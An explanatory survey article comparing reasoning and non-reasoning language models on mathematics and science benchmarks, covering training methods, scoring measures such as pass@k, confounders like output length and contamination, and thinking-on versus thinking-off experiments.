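# Reasoning and non-reasoning language models on quantitative problems: what the comparisons show and what confounds them

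## What separates a reasoning model from a non-reasoning one, and how they are scored

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers, checking its steps and changing its approach along the way. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, followed in January 2025. On quantitative problems that take several steps, reasoning models usually score higher than non-reasoning ones, often much higher.

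It is harder to tell how much of that lead comes from the reasoning training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares two models from the Allen Institute for AI on the same tests. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, the reasoning model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 80.6%. OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, an older model of the same size that answers without a long working-out, scored 4.6%. The 76-point gap can't be attributed to reasoning training alone, because the institute also changed its pretraining data, its fine-tuning data and much else between the two releases.

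### How developers make each kind

Reasoning and non-reasoning models both start as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3-Base). A base model does not reliably answer a question it is given. It may instead continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the usual next step as two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of requests and good responses, still by next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the "non-reasoning" side of most comparisons. Guo and colleagues point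 out a weakness in the human-written responses used as targets, which often leave out the reflection and verification that went into them.

One way to get a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The developer collects problems with known answers, the model writes attempts, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Guo and colleagues tried this in an unusually bare form. They took DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and sampled 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned reward for a correct result and for putting its working between a pair of marker tags. Nothing scored the working itself. The training algorithm then turned each attempt's reward *r* into an "advantage", its distance from the average of its group in standard deviations:

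$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and count only the correctness reward, which is 1 or 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and the question gives no training signal, so Ettinger and colleagues discard these groups. RLVR can therefore use only questions that the model already answers correctly some of the time, which is one source of the dispute over whether it adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

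The bare recipe produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them, typically where the model went back over an earlier step. Even within this one run, accuracy and length are hard to separate, because both the score and the average length jumped when the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

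Guo and colleagues note, however, that the base model's pretraining data already contained plenty of reasoning traces, and that the web pages in it included many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's output also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make DeepSeek-R1, they began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, followed by a round of reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same test.

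The other route is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. To make a reasoning model this way, the developer has an existing reasoning model write long traces and fine-tunes the student on them. This is much the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with different text. The two routes are easy to combine. Ettinger and colleagues began the post-training of Olmo 3 Think with about 2.3 million examples, whose traces came largely from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and applied RLVR only at the end.

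Distillation can work with very little data. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The fine-tuned model scored 17.1% on 256 competition problems, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model more than twice its size. Twenty worked solutions cannot contain much new mathematics, so they more likely brought out a way of working that the base model could already support. The same fine-tuning did not work on smaller base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

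### Where the line blurs

It would be convenient if some ingredient appeared in every reasoning model and in no other. None does.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Instruction-tuned models also produce one, either by default or because the prompt asks for it, so its presence does not identify a reasoning model. The chains differ in length and character. When Du and colleagues prompted a non-reasoning model for long, reflective solutions, the ones they kept averaged about 1,200 tokens, while the reasoning traces in their training sets averaged 3,400 or more. The natural gap is probably wider, because they discarded non-reasoning solutions under 1,000 tokens and picked reasoning traces close to 3,000.

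RLVR does not separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones either, because developers use it on both. OLMo 2 Instruct, the model that scored 4.6% on AIME, was trained with it (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). So was Olmo 3 Instruct, which its developers wanted to answer briefly. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 also share a base model that was already trained on thinking traces, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in the last part of its training.

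Hybrid models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 family of 2025, use one set of weights to answer with thinking switched on or off. Other developers offer several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS has low, medium and high settings, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results at five effort levels. For all these models, "reasoning" describes how the model is run as much as the model itself, and some reasoning behavior may persist when thinking is switched off.

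Du and colleagues count a base model as having entered "reasoning mode" if, after a little training on long traces, it clearly outperforms a much larger non-reasoning model on hard mathematics. This definition suits their experiment but is unsuitable for comparing the two kinds of model, because it assumes that reasoning models do better. The safer criterion is the one given at the start, whether developers trained the model to produce a long working-out before the answer, together with a note of whether thinking was on during the test.

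An invented problem shows the difference in style. A tank holds 240 litres and is a quarter full. A pump adds 18 litres a minute while a leak drains 3 litres a minute. How many minutes pass before the tank is full? A short chain of thought might run:

> A quarter of 240 is 60, so 180 litres are missing. The net inflow is 18 − 3 = 15 litres a minute. 180 / 15 = 12. Answer: 12 minutes.

A long trace might run:

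> The tank holds 240 litres. The pump adds 18 a minute and the leak takes 3, so the level rises by 15 a minute. 240 / 15 = 16, so it takes 16 minutes to fill. Wait, let me check that. In 16 minutes the tank gains 16 × 15 = 240 litres. But it was already a quarter full, which is 60 litres. That would make 300 litres, and the tank only holds 240, so I used the wrong amount. The level has to rise by 240 − 60 = 180 litres. 180 / 15 = 12. Let me check again. 12 × 15 = 180, and 60 + 180 = 240, which is exactly full. I can also check it in steps. After 10 minutes the level is 60 + 150 = 210, and 2 more minutes add 30, which gives 240. The answer is 12 minutes.

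The short solution takes 37 tokens and the long one 171, counting every word, number, operator and punctuation mark as one token. (Real tokenizers divide text a little differently.) Both are right, so the extra 134 tokens made no difference on a problem this easy. But if the short solution had opened with the same slip, dividing 240 by 15, no later step would have caught it. Longer problems leave more room for slips, so checking is more useful on them.

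### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of mathematics tests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) track how useful these tests have remained over time. Both papers come from the team behind MathArena, a public site that runs models on recent competitions.

| Test | Size and level | Answer | Leading models by late 2026 |
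|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 test problems; primary-school word problems | A number | Saturated; Balunovic and colleagues already called it largely so in 2025 |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from the larger MATH set; school competitions | A number or expression | Saturated; DeepSeek-R1 had 97.3% in early 2025 |
| AIME | 30 problems a year, in two papers of 15 | A whole number from 0 to 999 | Saturated; GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 papers |
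| HMMT (February) | 33 usable problems in 2026; a harder university-run tournament for schools | A number or expression | Saturated; GPT-5.5 scored 97% |
| USAMO and IMO | 6 problems each; national and international olympiads | A full proof, marked out of 7 | At or near full marks on the 2026 papers |

A final answer is easy to check but can overstate a model's reasoning, since the model can reach the right number by spotting a pattern or trying every case. In 2025, the best models averaged about 90% on final-answer competitions, but Balunovic and colleagues found that they scored below 40% on that year's IMO, which grades full proofs. Proof scores have since risen. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on USAMO 2026, compared with just under 5% for the best model available before the 2025 paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on IMO 2026 without tools.

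A proof's score depends partly on who or what grades it. On USAMO 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues had three language models grade every proof and then reviewed the grades by hand. Claude Opus 4.6's final score was 47.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three judges, had given it 66.1%. Anthropic counted an IMO proof as correct only if all three of its model judges agreed that it was, and also had human experts grade one solution to each problem.

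Dekoninck and colleagues have retired AIME and HMMT from their active suite because the leading models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart. They still consider the tests useful for small models and new training methods, which most controlled studies of reasoning examine. For the strongest systems, they now draw questions from new research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October 2026 set of final-answer questions. The best score on formal proofs, which a program verifies line by line, is lower, at 47.2%.

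### Counting successes

A model that samples its output can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so anyone reporting a score has to state how many attempts it is based on and how they were combined.

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Evaluators usually estimate it by running every problem several times and averaging the results, and some papers call this average avg@k. MathArena runs each problem four times, Ettinger and colleagues run each AIME problem 32 times, and Du and colleagues use 64 runs. Repeated runs reduce the random variation from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems on the test. Balunovic and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by treating each problem as an independent trial with probability *p* of being solved, which gives a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) for *N* problems.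 With 30 problems and a score of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Running exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of *k* from the *n* would contain a success. The choice fails only if all *k* come from the *n* − *c* wrong attempts, which gives the unbiased formula

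$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems. Take *n* = 16 and *c* = 4. Pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%. Pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, about 73%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 68%, and on average it comes out too low.

Majority vote (maj@k, or "consensus") samples *k* answers and submits the most frequent one. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the vote succeeds when no wrong answer appears more than three times, but fails when one appears five times. On AIME 2024, voting over 16 samples raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

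These measures capture different things. A majority vote can be taken without knowing the right answer, but picking the one correct attempt out of *k* requires a way to recognise it. Pass@k therefore measures whether a model can produce a correct answer within *k* attempts, not what a user without a checker would get. In a 2025 example from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 had a pass@1 of 69% on the four AIME problems Epoch rated hardest, which fits 11 correct attempts out of 16. It solved each problem at least once in four tries, so its pass@4 was 100%. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found published results that mix these measures. Comparing one model's pass@k with another's pass@1 is of very little use.

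### What else changes when the model changes

Swap a non-reasoning model for a reasoning one and several other things usually change too. Any of them could produce a difference in score that looks like an effect of reasoning. These are the confounders:

- Pretraining data: what the base model read, including whether it had already met the test problems (contamination) or other models' reasoning traces.
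- Size, meaning the number of parameters.
- Post-training data. A newer model may have seen more mathematics, or better mathematics, whatever the style of its solutions.
- Output length, both what the model tends to write and the token budget, the most that the evaluator allows.
- The prompt. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the phrase "think step by step", once a standard way to improve answers, made Gemini 3 Flash stop its reasoning too early and lowered its score.
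- Sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into each choice of token) and the number of attempts.
- Tools, such as a calculator or the ability to run code, and the number of times the model may use them.

Holding a confounder fixed means making it the same for both models, so that it cannot explain the difference between them. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct at the same size share a base model, so pretraining data and size are fixed. Their post-training data and output lengths still differ. Comparing a hybrid model with its reasoning mode on and off holds all the training fixed, but not the output length.

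Identical settings can still favour some models over others. MathArena at first allowed every model 20 tool calls on a set of programming-heavy problems, but some open-weight models repeatedly hit that limit. When Dekoninck and colleagues raised it to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%, while proprietary models, which had kept more closely to the limit, were less affected.

Output length is hard to separate from reasoning training as an explanation, because producing longer working is a large part of what the training does. With a 500-token cap on both models, the reasoning model may run out of room before it reaches an answer. Without a cap, it may use ten times as much computation as the other model. An evaluator can equalise the tokens per attempt, or let the non-reasoning model make more attempts until the totals match, and these two methods may favour different models.

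## Comparisons of released models

The simplest way to look for an effect of reasoning training is to give the same test to a released reasoning model and a released non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, did something close to this by comparing o1 with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same company. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek had released just before it.

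| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gap | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 40.6 |
| MATH (OpenAI) or MATH-500 (DeepSeek) | 60.3 | 94.8 | 34.5 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 7.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 50.6 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 2.3 |

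All figures are percentages for a single attempt. Both gaps are widest on AIME, where a solution takes many steps, and very small on MMLU, where the non-reasoning models already scored close to 90%.

The size of the OpenAI gap on AIME depends on the version of o1. The company ran o1 at its maximum setting for thinking time, and it led GPT-4o by 65 points. The version that people could use on the day of the announcement, o1-preview, scored 44.6%, a lead of 35 points. OpenAI also gives two scores for GPT-4o, 12% in the body of the announcement and 9.3% in the appendix.

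DeepSeek's pair is the better comparison, because V3 and R1 share a base model, as the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 do. Guo and colleagues also found a gap on a newer test, a 15-problem AIME paper from 2025 that came out after R1's training. V3 solved 3.3 problems on average and R1 solved 11.3, a gap of 53 percentage points. That is wider than the gap on the 2024 test, though 15 problems are too few to be confident that it grew. R1's lead does not seem to come from having trained on the 2024 problems.

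Output length is another confound. Guo and colleagues also collected 366 problems from competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens. R1 wrote about twelve times as much text, so its 37-point lead combines the effects of its training and the extra computation.

### Partners that are not quite partners

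Outsiders often can't tell whether two released models differ only in their reasoning training. Epoch AI, writing about a year after o1's release, calls GPT-4o only the "likely predecessor" of o1. For o1's successor, o3, Epoch thinks both GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 are plausible starting points. If o3 was built on GPT-4.1, anyone who attributes its whole advantage over GPT-4o to reasoning is also including the improvements from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

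DeepSeek publishes much more about its models, and the comparison has a different problem, which is that V3, a non-reasoning model, learned partly from a reasoning one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 series into V3 during post-training. According to Epoch, the teacher was an earlier version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on its previous model, V2.5.

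DeepSeek trained V2.5 in two ways to measure the effect of this kind of data. Trained on ordinary short solutions, V2.5 scored 74.6% on MATH-500 and wrote 769 tokens per answer. Trained on solutions from the R1-type models, it scored 83.2% and wrote 1,510 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, the score rose from 31.1% to 37.4% and the length hardly changed. Because the better scores came with longer answers, DeepSeek then chose settings for V3 that balanced accuracy and length.

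V3 is an unusual non-reasoning model because it was distilled from a reasoning model. It scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek credits the distillation for V3's lead over other non-reasoning models in mathematics. The 41-point gap between V3 and R1 would probably be larger if V3 had never learned from a reasoning model. Comparing R1 with GPT-4o instead gives a gap of 70 points, but those models also differ in base model, size and the rest of their training. Neither gap isolates the effect of reasoning training.

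Guo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a small model, Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so its pretraining data could hardly contain the outputs of reasoning models. After reinforcement learning alone, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025 the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. These gaps of about 14 points are far smaller than the headline ones, but they come from a 7-billion-parameter model and are hard to attribute to training on other models' reasoning.

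The test can also favour one of the two models being compared. In *AI4Math*, Peñaloza Perez, Lopez Orozco and colleagues (2025) had six students write 105 new university-level problems in Spanish, then ran several models on the originals and on English translations. In English, with no instruction to work step by step, the reasoning model o3-mini solved 77.1% and GPT-4o solved 40.0%. The difference between R1 (72.4%) and V3 (62.9%) was not statistically significant.

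That last result should not be read as a tie, because the test put both models at a disadvantage. Peñaloza Perez and colleagues ran each model once per condition and capped every output at 2,500 tokens, less than a third of what R1 used on average for competition problems. The way the problems were written also worked against GPT-4o. During the writing sessions, students scored a point whenever GPT-4o failed their problem, and the organisers flagged the problems it solved easily for revision or removal.

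The answer key also looks unreliable. Two of the four sample problems printed in the paper have wrong answers. One asks for the combined area of two squares inside a semicircle of diameter 10. The key gives 40, but the semicircle's own area is only 39.3, and the right answer is 25. The other asks for the weight of the largest cylinder that can be cut from a sphere of weight *p*. The key gives 3*p*/(4√2), about 0.53*p*, but a cylinder weighing *p*/√3, about 0.58*p*, also fits. A model that solves such a problem correctly is marked wrong, which lowers the strongest models' scores most and narrows the differences between them.

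### Turning a gap into training compute

A gap in percentage points is hard to compare across tests, since ten points near the top of a test may take far more improvement than ten points in the middle. Epoch AI tried to express the gap as the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced the same score, which it calls the compute-equivalent gain.

The calculation starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, for which Epoch has both test scores and estimates of training compute. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to those points. One common form, with *C* for the compute, is

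$$s(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

where *m* sets the position of the curve and *k* its steepness. Epoch then takes the reasoning model's score and reads off the compute *C\** at which the curve reaches it. Dividing by the compute of the non-reasoning partner, *C*₀, gives the gain:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C^*}{C_0}, \qquad s(C^*) = \text{score of the reasoning model}$$

As a hypothetical example, let *k* = 2 and *m* = 25, and suppose the non-reasoning model used 10²⁵ operations and scored 50%. If its reasoning counterpart scores 88%, the curve reaches that score at about 10²⁶ operations, so the gain is about 10. If the counterpart scores 98%, the gain is nearly 90. If the true curve is half as steep, with *k* = 1, a score of 88% implies a gain of about 98. The slope is estimated from a few models, and small errors in it cause large errors in the estimated gain.

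Epoch estimated a roughly ninefold gain for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation on the hardest level of the MATH problems and on a mock AIME, with o1-preview, two settings of o1, and o3 as the reasoning models. It also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with, which would be a small increase for a tenfold gain, although each answer costs more to generate.

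Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Epoch calculated its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet both ways. It then divided the larger gain by the smaller to separate the effect of longer thinking from that of reasoning training. The two contributed about equally. Because the contributions multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the share attributed to training also reflects longer output. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the output by another factor of 10 to 20. Larger token budgets tend to give larger gains, so a different budget would have changed the split.

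Epoch calls several aspects of its own method "quite suspicious". It had few data points, and some of the scores may reflect contamination. It also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, because Anthropic describes the newer model, without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of the older one. Epoch could not do the calculation for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok, which had too few models to fit a curve, or for Gemini, for which it had no compute estimates.

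Epoch also left out other progress in training methods, which it thinks may make its estimate too low. Newer models in a family usually have better training as well as more compute. The fitted curve attributes the gains from both to compute, so it is too steep and understates how much extra compute would be needed to match the reasoning model's score. The estimate would be pushed too high if the reasoning model had better data or fine-tuning unrelated to reasoning. Nobody outside the companies can say which error is larger. The factor of 10 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a few mathematics and science tests in 2024 and early 2025.

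### Where the gap is large

In OpenAI's announcement, o1's lead over GPT-4o on the science questions in GPQA Diamond was largest in physics and smallest in biology. In physics, o1 scored 92.8% and GPT-4o 59.5%, a lead of 33 points. The scores were 64.7% and 40.2% in chemistry, and 69.2% and 61.6% in biology, where the lead was under 8 points.

Xiang, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Computational Linguistics*, found much the same over a wider range of subjects, comparing o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with non-reasoning models in 30 sub-disciplines from six scientific domains. The reasoning models did significantly better in mathematics and physics, while the non-reasoning models remained competitive on factual or observational problems, for instance in biology and geography.

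They also examined the solutions, using a language model as judge and human experts to validate its judgments. R1 wrote more elaborate working, some of it redundant, which was associated with better results on harder tasks. o1 was often clearer and more efficient on simpler problems but struggled with complex ones. Two reasoning models can differ considerably in how they solve problems, so a result for one pair of models may not apply to another.

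The difference between subjects is plainer in a very small model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on R1's outputs. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score, and beat GPT-4o on MATH-500 by 83.9% to 74.6%. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against GPT-4o's 49.9%. Long reasoning evidently made up for the model's small size in competition mathematics, but not on questions that also need a lot of scientific knowledge.

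Still, the benefit extends beyond mathematics. Epoch averaged the scores of its reasoning and non-reasoning pairs on each of its tests. About 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 points. The tests with little or no gain included GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location, and a test of creative writing. Epoch suspects that reasoning training helps most on tasks where a program can check the answer, since developers can most easily train on those. It also points out that such tasks make up most benchmarks, so a survey of benchmarks will tend to overstate the advantage of reasoning models.

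### How much of the gap is better recall

On a science question, long reasoning might help a model draw better conclusions from the facts it has, or recall a relevant fact that a short answer would have missed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, using a method they call KRUX.

In a method Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML, a model first works through a question. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts the general facts from the working, leaving out anything specific to the question or its answer. Finally, the researchers place those facts before the question and give both to the same model or a different one. One example question is why an AC motor needs a variable voltage when it runs on a variable-frequency supply, and the extracted facts include that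 induction motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency.

Li and colleagues made their reasoning models by fine-tuning two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The versions trained only on mathematics, with about 462,000 traces, are the most useful here because this fine-tuning added no biology or chemistry. They still improved on SciReas, a collection of reasoning-heavy questions that Li and colleagues drew from ten existing science benchmarks. The Qwen model's score rose from 37.1% to 42.0%, and the Llama model's rose from 31.3% to 35.5%.

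The results below are for Qwen and Qwen-Math, the version trained on mathematical reasoning. The MMLU-Pro questions are a filtered sample from that benchmark, which is a harder successor to MMLU.

| Model answering | Source of the supplied facts | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 34.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen | Qwen-Math | 36.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen-Math | Qwen-Math | 39.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen | DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2 | 68.9 |
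| Qwen-Math | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.5 | 74.0 |

When each model uses its own facts, Qwen-Math scores 7.9 points higher than Qwen on MMLU-Pro. Giving Qwen the facts that Qwen-Math generated closes 4.6 points of that gap, a little over half. For Llama, the same step closes 6.2 of 11.9 points. The facts were not new to the original models. When Li and colleagues tested both Qwen versions on the facts that Qwen-Math had used for GPQA, the original got 72.3% right and Qwen-Math 73.0%. The reasoning training seems to have made the model better at recalling facts it had already learned.

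But recall can't be the whole explanation. When both models receive the same, better facts from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Math still leads by 5.1 points on MMLU-Pro, about two thirds of its original lead. By this comparison, recall accounts for about a third of the lead, compared with over half when Qwen-Math's facts are supplied. On GPQA, supplying Qwen-Math's facts closes about half the gap, while supplying R1's facts to both models widens it from 5.2 to 6.3 points. Differences of this size are close to the variation that Li and colleagues saw when they only reordered the facts.

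R1's facts had the largest effect in the table, raising the untrained Qwen well above Qwen-Math working alone. The contrast was sharper on a set of laboratory biology tasks, where training on mathematical reasoning lowered Qwen's score slightly, from 32.4% to 30.2%, while R1's facts raised it to 41.4%. Some of this gain may not come from knowledge, since a list of relevant facts also hints at how to approach the problem. Li and colleagues therefore treat the gain as an upper bound on the effect of knowledge. Their models also have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a frontier model, which has far more knowledge, might gain less from being given facts.

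### Applied calculations

Many quantitative problems outside competitions need both knowledge and a chain of calculations. In one SciReas problem, 49 g of potassium chlorate decomposes and gives off oxygen, which reacts with 10.8 g of a metal that is only 20% pure. The solver has to find how much carbon would turn the resulting oxide back into metal. The question does not name the metal but describes it as amphoteric (it reacts with both acids and bases) and among the most abundant in the earth's crust.

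That points to aluminium. At 20% purity, 10.8 g contains 2.16 g of aluminium, or 0.08 moles, which forms 0.04 moles of aluminium oxide. Removing the oxygen as carbon dioxide takes 0.06 moles of carbon, or 0.72 g. Each step is easy, but a solver who forgets the purity will be wrong by a factor of five. Li and colleagues left out questions that can nearly be answered by recalling a fact about each option, such as one about which molecule has a certain symmetry.

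One study ran several reasoning models on science and engineering questions at low and high reasoning effort. The results show how much additional reasoning changes scores on applied problems, but not how a model without reasoning training would score. On SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, o3-mini rose from 46.0% at low effort to 66.3% at high effort, while the other five models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +4.2 points. On a selection of science and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, whose fields include civil, electrical and nuclear engineering, o3-mini gained 13.5 points, GPT-5 gained 3.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.3.

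Low effort was often enough for the stronger models, but extra effort helped more on questions that contained mathematics than on those that did not. Li and colleagues also made a harder set, SciReas-Pro, from 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. High effort raised GPT-5's score by 3.0 points on the full collection and 12.2 on the harder set. Choosing questions this way should increase the gain somewhat, but GPT-5 was not used to choose them, so the questions on which longer thinking helps are to some extent the same for different models. The gaps between non-reasoning and reasoning models (GPT-4.1 and o3, V3 and R1) were also wider on SciReas-Pro.

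### The disappearing non-reasoning partner

By 2026 the leading laboratories had made this kind of comparison difficult to repeat. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with Instant and Thinking variants, but IE University's *How Big Tech Is Rewriting Its LLM Strategy* describes both as having adaptive reasoning, which uses more computation when a task needs it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, has adaptive thinking that is always on, according to Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026).

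Google's Gemini 4 models have adjustable reasoning levels. Willison (2026), a programmer who maintains a tool for running language models, lists low, medium and high for Carbon, and those three plus "xhigh" for Hydrogen and Neon, with no "off" level for any of them. When asked to draw a pelican, Hydrogen used 5,311 output tokens at high and 31,477 at xhigh, and the cost rose from about 4 cents to 24 cents.

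None of these flagships has an obvious non-reasoning counterpart. Developers still release separate instruction-tuned models, such as Olmo 3 Instruct in late 2025, but for the strongest systems the available comparison is increasingly between two settings of one model.

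## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Comparing one model with thinking on and off is better controlled than comparing two released models. Both settings use the same weights, so they share all their training, including any test problems that leaked into the training data.

Output length still differs, usually several-fold, and so does the prompt template, because the switch is text in the prompt. The bigger problem is that both settings use weights already changed by reasoning training. Suppose an instruction-tuned model scores 20% on a test, and after reasoning training it scores 45% with thinking off and 70% with thinking on. The difference between the two settings is 25 points, but training and thinking together added 50. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training and longer thinking contributed equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement, which suggests that comparing the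 two settings can miss a large part of the gain.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) ran two models with thinking on and off. They treat thinking as a setting that a user can change, and do not claim to have isolated the effect of the reasoning text.

### Skipping the thinking block

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, has no setting to turn thinking off. It always writes its thinking between two markers before giving a final solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) got around this by filling in the thinking block themselves with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then goes straight to the solution. It still works through the problem in steps there, so it produces a short chain of thought rather than a bare answer.

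The comparison covered seven tests of mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving. With no limit on length, skipping the thinking block cut the output by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1. This made no difference to the score on the two theorem-proving tests. On the other five, the model did worse without thinking when it had a single attempt, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts, *k*, grew, and at the largest *k* the two settings had about the same pass@k.

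Ma and colleagues then gave both settings the same token budget. When the output reached the limit, they closed the thinking block if it was still open, then inserted "Final Answer:" to make the model answer. With a budget of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it on AMC 2023, an easier American competition than AIME.

The 700-token limit confounds that result. Long working rarely fits within it (a much smaller model from the same series averages 4,887 tokens on MATH-500), so the model often had to guess from unfinished work with thinking on, whereas it could finish its shorter solutions with thinking off. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on pass@1, although skipping it was still better from pass@2 upwards. LiveCodeBench was an exception, with thinking ahead on pass@1 even at low budgets. Ma and colleagues say this is because skipping the thinking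 block hardly shortened the answers there.

To explain why repeated attempts favour the short answers, Ma and colleagues measured how varied the answers to each question were, using the entropy of the answer distribution. Neither setting gave consistently more varied answers on average, but the variety was often more even across questions without thinking. On AIME 2025 at 3,500 tokens, the standard deviation of the entropy was 1.37 without thinking and 2.06 with it. If a model almost always gives the same wrong answer to a question, extra attempts rarely help, so a more even spread could improve pass@k. Ma and colleagues think this explains only part of the effect.

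In theorem proving, where a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt, many short attempts without thinking, run in parallel, beat the thinking mode while taking a seventh of the time and using a quarter of the tokens. On the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, where there was no checker, choosing among the attempts by the model's confidence gave slightly better accuracy than thinking in about a ninth of the time.

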